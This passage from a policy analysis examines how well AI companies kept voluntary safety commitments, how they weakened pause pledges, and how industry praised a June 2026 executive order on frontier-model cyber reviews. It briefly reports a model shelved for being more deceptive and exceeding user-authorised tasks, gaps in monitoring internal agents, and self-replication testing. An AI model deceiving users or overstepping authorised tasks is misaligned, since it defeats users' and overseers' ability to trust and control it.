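| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% or 17% | The study gives both figures |

Companies did well where a promise matched their commercial interests. Describing what a model can do is also how they sell it.

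The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Signing early probably doesn't explain the gap. Inflection signed in July and scored 36.7%, well below the September average. The other six July signers averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. At the end of 2024, these six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry safety group. They are mostly large companies at or near the frontier, with more staff to do the work and write it up. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better, which is close to the critics' complaint that companies had promised what they were already doing.

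### Default points and silent companies

Wang and colleagues report an average score for weight security of 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body, and in both places they say that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. They also say in the body that no company got full marks, but then the 22.9% average can't be right. Each company could earn up to three points, so if 11 earned none and the other five earned at most two each, the total could not exceed 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

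The discrepancy comes from Palantir, which received all three points in the score table by default because it was not considered a frontier model developer. The table therefore has ten zeros, one perfect score and a total of 11 points out of 48, or 22.9%. If Palantir scores zero instead, there are 11 zeros and eight points, or 16.7%. The lower figure better describes what companies could show, because only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned points with evidence.

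Default points also lift the overall average. Eight companies without image or audio models each got four points for watermarking. IBM got four of its 16 points this way and scored 12 out of 26, or 46%, on the other questions. Without these 32 points and Palantir's three, the average for the whole group falls to about 50%. The eight companies with such models averaged about 84% on watermarking, so they seem to have largely kept that promise.

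Other scores may be too low, because companies got no credit for work they did not disclose. They had promised to publish evidence about only one of the eight commitments, public reporting. A company could guard its weights carefully and say nothing about it, perhaps because describing its defences would help a thief. IBM, for example, sells security services against insider threats but scored zero because it did not clearly say that it used such protections when training its own models.

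Silence about bounties is stronger evidence of a shortfall, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has to tell them about the reward. The eight zeros for bounties therefore probably reflect missing or inadequate programmes.

The scoring was sometimes generous too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although the paper notes that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, even though the paper found no sign that members shared sensitive information about risks there.

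Companies' own accounts of their progress are not a good substitute for outside assessment. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, which the paper counted as public reporting instead. Salesforce took credit for a bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists each commitment next to what the company has done about it.

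The scores measure how well companies' public conduct matched the commitments. Without a baseline from July 2023, even perfect scores would not show how much the commitments changed that conduct.

### Two checks from 2024

A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and reporting.

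Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought even these programmes arguably complied, because the commitments were so vaguely worded. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the dangers listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a step towards self-replication.

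Judgements of whether a company has kept its promises can depend heavily on the method used. Transformer found that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with the company's models, but Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks, saying that it had extended the programme to cover them. OpenAI may have changed the rules in between, or the two sets of assessors may have interpreted them differently.

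Wang and colleagues also gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. Yet the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, and a whistleblower said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI had promised to test its models but had not promised a minimum testing time. Critics worry about this kind of pressure, and a score based on published documents would not reflect it.

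### The 2026 safety index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The experts applied their own standard of good practice, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise.

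The four companies that had signed the 2023 commitments ranked above the five that had not. This is only weak evidence that the commitments made companies safer, because the signers may already have been more careful or under more scrutiny in Washington. Three of the five non-signers are also Chinese, and the White House was never likely to recruit them.

The institute campaigns for strict regulation, and two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether the company's staff signed the institute's statement on superintelligence. Mistral objected that the method did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its weights for others to download, but so does Z.ai, which did better. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify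 what companies report about themselves.

Even so, the index contains useful evidence about two of the 2023 promises. Companies had promised to involve independent experts in red-teaming. By 2026 all the leading developers used outside testers, but the Future of Life Institute found that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. Payment gives testers a reason to want to be invited back, though it does not make their results wrong.

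Companies have made at least formal progress on sharing information. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to tell each other about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents they had discussed. Secrecy may be sensible when a flaw has not been fixed, but it prevents the public from verifying the forum's claim.

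Participation in the index is also voluntary, and companies can stop taking part. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for the one after it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had presented the earlier edition as a win for transparency because five leading companies took part for the first time.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, and four more companies joined later. The main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The deadline made this promise easier to check than most of those from 2023.

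The companies also promised that their frameworks would set thresholds for intolerable risk. According to the UK government, in the most extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This went much further than the 2023 commitments, which did not require a company to act on its test results. But each company would choose its own thresholds.

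By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 12 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies, including IBM and Samsung, as having failed to honour the commitment.

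Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in the July 2026 index, more than a year after the deadline. Nobody had the power to penalise them. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires companies to write a framework and give it to EU officials, but not to publish it.

The deadline still seems to have been useful. Every American frontier developer that signed did publish something, including xAI, which had stayed out of the White House commitments. But a company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little.

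*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria were based largely on practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only what the companies wrote down, and their actual practice could be better or worse.

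Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So even if comparing a young industry with aviation seems unfair, most companies could promise much more without inventing new practices.

All 12 companies published a framework as promised, but it's doubtful that many kept the central Seoul promise to say clearly what would make them stop. The frameworks were especially weak on defining how much risk the companies would tolerate. All 12 scored below 25% on this because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that an outsider could check. Most companies also left themselves discretion over whether to pause.

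Some of the strongest promises came from companies that do not build the most capable models. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on external audits because it committed to one every year, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, these promises become harder to make as a company's models become more capable, which is when the promises start to matter.

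### Rewriting the promise

A company can avoid violating its safety framework by changing it first. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording directly.

| Company and versions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | It may show outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
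| xAI, February to August 2025 | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | It would update its safety case through red-teaming and new threat models | It may update its safety case if monitoring suggests a need |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress | The same threshold, measured against unspecified "historical rates" |
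| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | No provision about competitors' risks | It can consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. If a company changes a single word in its promise to update one, from "will" to "may", it can leave the safety case unchanged without breaking the promise.

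Neither company gave a clear reason for these changes. They may have learned that the earlier wording was impractical, and their internal practices may not have changed. Google DeepMind's later framework also covers more dangers, including manipulation and the risks of using models inside the company. But without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing out of its commitments.

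The last change in the table reflects a wider trend of making safety promises depend on what competitors do. In 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to allow the company to adjust its safety requirements in response to rivals' behaviour. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat, so it would not cover a model if another company had released one that made the same attack possible.

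Anthropic had a similar clause even before its 2026 rewrite. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little extra risk. It also said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

This reasoning works for one company but not for the industry. Suppose three companies sell equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would barely reduce the danger, because the other two would still be on sale. If all three reason this way, all three models stay on sale, even though withdrawing them all would remove the danger.

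Anthropic went further in 2026. In version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its models outpaced its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, it now commits only to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, published a long explanation of its reasons.

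One of the institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative.

There is a reasonable case for conditional promises, because a company can lose a lot by stopping alone. A promise to hold back as long as rivals do may also be easier to believe than an unconditional promise to sacrifice the business. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

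But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model contained no such exception in the wording the governments announced. The new clauses also let each company judge whether its rivals have been careful enough. In the two-company example, each firm would hold back only if it was confident that the other would too. A conditional framework puts that condition in writing but gives neither firm more reason to believe the other will hold back.

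The same problem affects the calls for a slowdown that companies made in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause, but no company promised to go first. As the institute points out, they wanted several companies and countries, including China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify.

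Law can affect these revisions too. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. A statute that set minimum contents for the promises would reduce the second incentive.

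### Holding a model back

Companies have sometimes limited access to their models when no law required it. In early April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a handful of trusted organisations, NDTV reported. The model had identified thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic did not offer the public a successor with stronger safeguards until June.

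Anthropic held back its most capable model from general sale for about two months, although the 2023 commitments did not require this. In the same year, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A company's written promises can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour, because it may do more or less than it promised.

The decision may have hurt Anthropic's business less than it seems. The institute described the model's abilities as unprecedented, so customers who couldn't get Mythos Preview probably had no equivalent to buy from a rival. Giving a few organisations early access also let Anthropic show what the model could do. The decision would have tested Anthropic's resolve more if OpenAI had been selling a similar model to everyone.

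OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a launch, because OpenAI made it while Anthropic and Google were selling competing models.

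Still, OpenAI had commercial reasons to be cautious. Businesses do not want an AI agent that handles their email or software to deceive them or exceed its instructions. This supports David Sacks's argument that customers already discipline developers, at least for failures that customers would notice. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted military use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This may be the costliest example of a company sticking to its own limits. But the pressure came from a customer, and Anthropic was defending its own policy rather than a promise to the government. It has been less firm on military work more broadly. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed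 earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026.

These decisions all concerned people outside the company. The 2023 promise to test models applied to major public releases, so a company could keep it while its own staff used a model that outsiders had not finished testing. OpenAI told the institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies in the index to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so its rivals may not be doing better.

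## What industry praise for a federal order shows

IBM, Anthropic and two large business groups praised Trump's June 2026 order soon after he signed it. What they were praising is unusually easy to check, because someone leaked the draft that Trump had declined to sign in May, and reporters then learned a good deal about who had lobbied for and against it.

### The May draft and the signed text

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). He signed a revised version on 2 June. Gizmodo published the whole draft in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which readers can compare with the signed order on the White House website.

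Both texts are mostly about the government's own computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and distribute patches. He told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

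Only section 3 deals with frontier models, and it works the same way in both versions. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government early access, and the two can then choose "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else. The developer can decline at any of these steps.

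| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Who decides which models are covered | The NSA's director | The NSA's director |
| Commerce Department's role in the consultations | Through the director of NIST | Through the commerce secretary and the director of NIST |

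The clause against licensing therefore wasn't a concession that Sacks won between May and June, and it can't explain why Trump rejected one version and signed the other. Axios reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the clause, but they may have done so before the draft leaked.

Axios also described the earlier version as having "stricter requirements", but this is true only of the number of days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, more accurately called the two versions "nearly identical". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences, the shorter window and the commerce secretary's new role. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to work for Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks might have won the battle over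 delaying the order but "lost the war" when Trump signed practically the same document.

### When the 30 days run

Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The 90 days in the draft ended at the same point. Many reports, including Fortune (2026) on the day of the signing and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, instead put the 30 days just before a model's public release.

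The difference matters when a developer releases a model in stages. Suppose a company gives the government a covered model on 1 September and uses the full 30 days. Its trusted partners, perhaps some banks and software makers, could get the model on 1 October. Trump set no length for this middle stage. If the company spent two months helping the partners fix their systems, the public would get the model on 1 December, 91 days after the government did.

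Anthropic had already released Mythos Preview in roughly this way. Officials had known about the model since February, two months before the first trusted organisations got access, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which draws on Politico's reporting.

The order is less clear about a company that launches publicly without first going to partners. The 30 days would then presumably end at the public launch, but the order has no rule for that case. Reporters who wrote "public release" may have been thinking of that case, or officials may have described the order to them that way.

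Industry officials asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, a Politico report. The request is a little odd, because in both versions the number of days is a maximum for companies that choose to take part, and companies don't need to shorten a review they can freely refuse. It makes sense if they expected that refusing would be difficult. The request is probably better evidence of how they saw the order than their public statements are.

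### Who objected in May

Three officials, including the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had briefed David Sacks on the order that week. He told them he could live with the order, though he wanted a shorter window, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which retells a Washington Post report. On Wednesday night he began raising concerns, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks had done this "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", and had derailed the order.

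Sacks warned Trump about China and about voluntary reviews becoming compulsory. He also argued that reviews could delay even small updates to existing models. Officials replied that the framework would not cover minor updates, and that a future administration could do what it liked regardless of what Trump signed. They were right about future administrations, but this also means the clause against licensing offers companies little protection after Trump leaves office.

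Earlier in May, Sacks had said on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist". He argued that Anthropic and other companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. This fairly describes what Anthropic had done, but the argument assumes that the next company to build such a model would do the same.

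Accounts conflict on whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, helped persuade Trump not to sign the order. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from them and Sacks had convinced him. Semafor also named all three, and added that they had found allies at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. Musk called the Post's account false. He said he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterwards.

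According to Enikos' *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the Post's report, one source said that Trump decided not to sign after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. He spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later on Thursday, and told his staff after those calls that the order could not go ahead. If that is right, Musk and Zuckerberg may have helped prolong the delay, but they did not stop the ceremony. The evidence about Sacks is much firmer, since several officials described his call and nobody has denied it.

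The delay may also have had more mundane causes. Four people told Politico that it happened partly because several chief executives could not come at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send someone more junior. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a source who thought Trump "just hates regulation". Nearly all these sources were anonymous, and some had reason to blame Sacks for the embarrassment.

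Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting system. Politico and Semafor also described OpenAI as supportive, and a senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the framework. Such an agreement is compatible with the industry's complaints about the 90 days, because a company can agree to follow a rule while lobbying to soften it.

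Sacks won only a short delay. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Trump gave his approval on the evening of 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window, according to WIRED. After that, praise from the industry was fairly predictable.

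### What the companies applauded

In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, published on the day of the signing, Krishna (2026) wrote that IBM "applauds" the order. He said that securing AI and open-source software was essential to trust and to American leadership, and he offered to support the federal effort to protect the nation's digital infrastructure. He did not mention covered frontier models, the NSA or the 30 days. Read literally, the statement praises the parts of the order about cybersecurity.

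Krishna did discuss AI oversight the next day, at an Axios event in New York. He said the order "kind of hits the Goldilock spot", meaning light regulation without a big bureaucracy. He also wanted guardrails that let the government "come and intercede" when it has evidence that something may be too dangerous, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*. But the order gives officials no new power to intercede. Under section 3, they can examine a covered model if its developer agrees, and they cannot stop its release.

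Krishna may have been thinking of the government's informal power. In the same interview he called the framework "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", because it is "hard to say no to the guy who sits behind the Oval Office desk". He added that the government could refuse to buy anything from a company that did not follow the framework, according to CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*. The order contains no such penalty. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, taking part might be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

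Krishna's remarks are more informative than IBM's written statement. He had no obvious reason to contradict the White House's description of the framework as voluntary, so he probably believed what he said. He liked the order even though he expected it to put real pressure on developers, which is some evidence against the cynical view that companies liked it because it required nothing of them.

The other statements were blander. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, applauded a "collaborative, innovation-driven approach" to cybersecurity. Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large American companies, welcomed the order and thanked the administration for consulting businesses while drafting it. Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". A reader could not tell from these quotations whether the order required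 developers to do anything.

### Whether the order touches IBM's own models

Nobody outside the government can say for certain which models are covered, because the threshold is classified. The best public clue comes from Sacks, who wrote in a post quoted by NewsBusters that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He gave Mythos as an example and said a small upgrade, such as from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would not count. The White House science office also said the government was not overseeing all new models.

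That description probably does not cover IBM's models. IBM mostly sells AI for ordinary business tasks, and it is not known for models that can find and exploit software flaws as Mythos can. Section 3 would require nothing of IBM unless it built something quite different.

IBM might well gain from the rest of the order. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools, and IBM sells security services. The company also said it was running its own effort to secure open-source software, which the new clearinghouse could support. The review of frontier models that IBM praised would mostly cover other companies' products, and IBM could even see a rival's most capable model early if it became one of the trusted partners.

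### What the order added to existing testing

Several frontier developers had already agreed to give the government early access before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The administration announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, four weeks before the order. The accounting firm EY told clients that the order formalised an opportunity for review that some developers had already accepted.

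The order did add a few things. The NSA would run the new cyber tests, and it can use classified information about foreign hackers and their targets. Kahn pointed out that CAISI's experts don't necessarily have access to that information. Officials would also help decide which companies received a dangerous model early, and the clearinghouse would give them a place to send the flaws the model uncovered.

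The government may also have wanted to do more of the testing itself. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do, and that the government now felt ready to test models on its own. If the NSA can do this, it might catch dangers that a company has missed.

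The order was also narrower than the agreements in the capabilities it covered. CAISI also evaluates whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, but a model becomes a covered frontier model only through its cyber capabilities. A developer whose model was dangerously capable in biology but mediocre at hacking would have no reason to use the new framework. The order also carried some risk of duplicating existing tests. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that companies already testing with CAISI could end up in a separate, classified process.

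Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft and thought it mainly added coordination to what CAISI was doing. They also took its costs seriously. A developer that gave the government 90 days would release its model later than one that did not. They were also unsure whether CAISI could keep up, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. But they called the draft about as modest an intervention as the government could put in writing. Without it, they argued, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that varied from case to case.

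The frontier developers gave up little by praising the order. They had already agreed to let one part of the government examine their models, and the order invited them to let another part do so, for a limited time and with a promise of confidentiality.

### Reactions to stricter and looser orders

Companies praised Biden's Executive Order 14110 even though it was the one federal step since 2023 that placed a general duty on AI developers, so their praise isn't limited to undemanding orders. The day after Biden signed it, the White House (2023) published a page of favorable reactions from Microsoft, Alphabet, Adobe and others. IBM's CEO, Krishna, also welcomed the order in *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, calling it "just the beginning" of ensuring responsible use of AI across the federal government.

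The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (July 2025) collects praise for the Trump administration's plan, which called for removing rules. It includes praise from IBM, Box and Business Roundtable, which had also praised Biden's order.

The December 2025 order against state AI laws is different because it offered developers relief. In *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, the law firm Fenwick told companies that their compliance burdens might fall if the order succeeded, but that they should still expect a period of legal uncertainty while states pushed back. The order left some state laws alone, including those on children and on state governments' own use of AI.

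Like the June order, the order to preempt state AI regulation had a false start. Someone leaked an early draft on 20 November, and the administration then apparently paused it while Congress again failed to block state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump on the day he signed the final version and asked Congress to make a national policy permanent. By May 2026, however, OpenAI was promoting new state rules, and Semafor reported that the White House had approved this despite the order.

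| Order or plan | What it asked of AI developers | Some reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Compulsory reports on very large models | IBM was "proud to join" Biden at the White House; Microsoft saw "another critical step forward"; Box called it "the gold standard" |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nothing compulsory; it favoured fewer rules | IBM "applauds" a "bold and timely" plan; Meta called it "a bold step"; Box found it "quite strong" |
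| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Nothing; it might spare them some state laws | The U.S. Chamber of Commerce "commends" Trump |
| June 2026 order | Nothing compulsory; early access for the government if they agree | IBM and TechNet applauded; Business Roundtable welcomed it; Anthropic called it "an important step" |

Industry praise for a federal order does not show whether the order imposed a legal duty. In 2023, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, called Biden's order "the gold standard for how governments should be regulating AI right now". Less than two years later, he praised a plan from Trump, who had revoked that order. Levie may have changed his mind, or he may have liked different things about each. He praised Biden's order for oversight "focused on practical risks" and Trump's plan for removing roadblocks.

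However, the reactions to Biden's order do not clearly show how companies respond to a real constraint. The reporting duty started at a level of computing power that probably no company had yet used to train a model. The companies also said little about that duty. Krishna welcomed the focus on how the government buys AI and argued for open-source development. Kent Walker of Alphabet wrote that the company was still reviewing the order, but was "confident that our long-standing AI responsibility practices will align with its principles". In other words, he expected the order to change little at Google. Krishna had similarly said that the 2023 commitments matched IBM's "own long-standing practices", according to BigDATAwire (2023).

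The two White House pages are also a biased sample, because an administration collecting praise leaves out its critics. The trade group NetChoice, for example, is missing from Biden's page, but on Trump's it accuses the Biden administration of trying to "command and control" the industry. Someone who read only Biden's page would not learn that some businesses disliked his approach.

A few statements go beyond approval. In 2025 Anthropic welcomed the Action Plan's support for safety testing, but also asked the administration to pay attention to catastrophic risks and keep strong export controls. A company that says what a policy lacks reveals some of its own views and takes a small risk, since the White House might have preferred simple praise.

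### How much praise should change anyone's mind

Praise is evidence that an order is weak only if companies praise weak orders more often than strong ones. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 200 orders, half constrain companies and half don't, and companies praise 60% of those that do and 90% of those that don't.

| | Companies praise it | Companies don't praise it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 orders that constrain companies | 60 | 40 |
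| 100 orders that don't | 90 | 10 |

An order picked at random from this set has a 50% chance of constraining companies. If companies praise it, the chance falls only to 40%, because 60 of the 150 praised orders constrain them. Silence is much more informative. If companies don't praise the order, the chance rises to 80%, because 40 of the 50 orders without praise constrain them.

In general, if companies praise a share *c* of constraining orders and a share *n* of the others, praise moves a 50% starting estimate to

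*c* / (*c* + *n*)

Only the ratio between the two shares matters. The next table, also with invented figures, shows how much the answer depends on who praises the order.

| Who praises the order | Share of constraining orders praised | Share of other orders praised | Chance that a praised order constrains companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the example above | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| A company that rarely praises rules it dislikes | 10% | 90% | 10% |
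| A company that the order would not cover | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Companies whose approval the president sought before signing | 95% | 98% | 49% |

IBM's praise for the June order is closest to the third row. If section 3 does not cover IBM's models, the company could praise the order just as warmly whether the reviews were strict or weak, so its praise should not change the estimate. The last row resembles what happened between 21 May and 2 June. Trump waited until he thought enough of the industry supported the order, so he was unlikely to be given one that the main companies would have attacked. The companies had influenced the text before any of them issued a statement.

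Praise from several companies may be little more evidence than praise from one, because companies belong to the same trade groups, talk to the same officials and want to stay on good terms with the same president. In the first example, if five companies praised an order and each had decided independently, the chance that it constrained them would drop from 50% to about 12%. If shared motives explain all five statements, the last four would barely change that chance.

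Nobody needs to start at 50% for the June order, because its text imposes no legal duty on developers, regardless of praise or criticism. But the text doesn't show whether companies would feel free to refuse. The lobbying over 14, 30 or 90 days and Krishna's phrase "not quite voluntary" are better evidence on that question than the praise, and both suggest that companies expected some pressure.

### Why companies praise orders

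Some of the praise was probably sincere. In his Fox Business interview in early May, before the draft leaked, Krishna had accepted national security reviews that took days or weeks. Thirty days roughly meets that standard, though 90 days would not. Because he had named his condition in advance, his approval in June seems to be more than politeness. Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly supported the draft when it still allowed 90 days and Trump might still have dropped it. Support for a stricter version while it could affect the outcome is better evidence of agreement than praise for a milder one after the signing. Even so, Anthropic was already holding Mythos back, so a framework that encouraged its rivals to do the same would have required relatively little sacrifice from it.

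Companies also want things from the government. Krishna's comment about federal purchasing applies to IBM as much as to any developer. IBM had praised Biden's order partly because of the government's "massive purchasing power". By June 2026 it was also planning a quantum chip factory in Albany with a $1 billion investment from the Trump administration, according to CEOInterviews. Anthropic had a different reason to be friendly, since the government had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier that year, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Praising an order on social media takes little effort, and officials who decide much larger matters might notice if a company didn't.

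Relief may also explain some of the praise. A company that had worried in May about the draft's 90 days could welcome the final order's 30, even if it would have preferred no order. Cooksey called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" but noted that much of what the industry had complained about remained. The draft may have made the final order look gentler. That is a good reason to compare any order with the law before it as well as with the version that companies avoided.

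Finally, a company may like an order because its requirements fall on other companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried that choosing trusted partners would let officials "pick winners and losers", since the companies left out could be less prepared for new attacks. A company that expected to be chosen would see this as an advantage. IBM could hope for early access to other companies' models and probably had none of its own to submit. Nothing Krishna said in June suggests that this was his motive, but a chief executive would be unlikely to mention such a motive publicly.

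## What puts force behind a voluntary commitment

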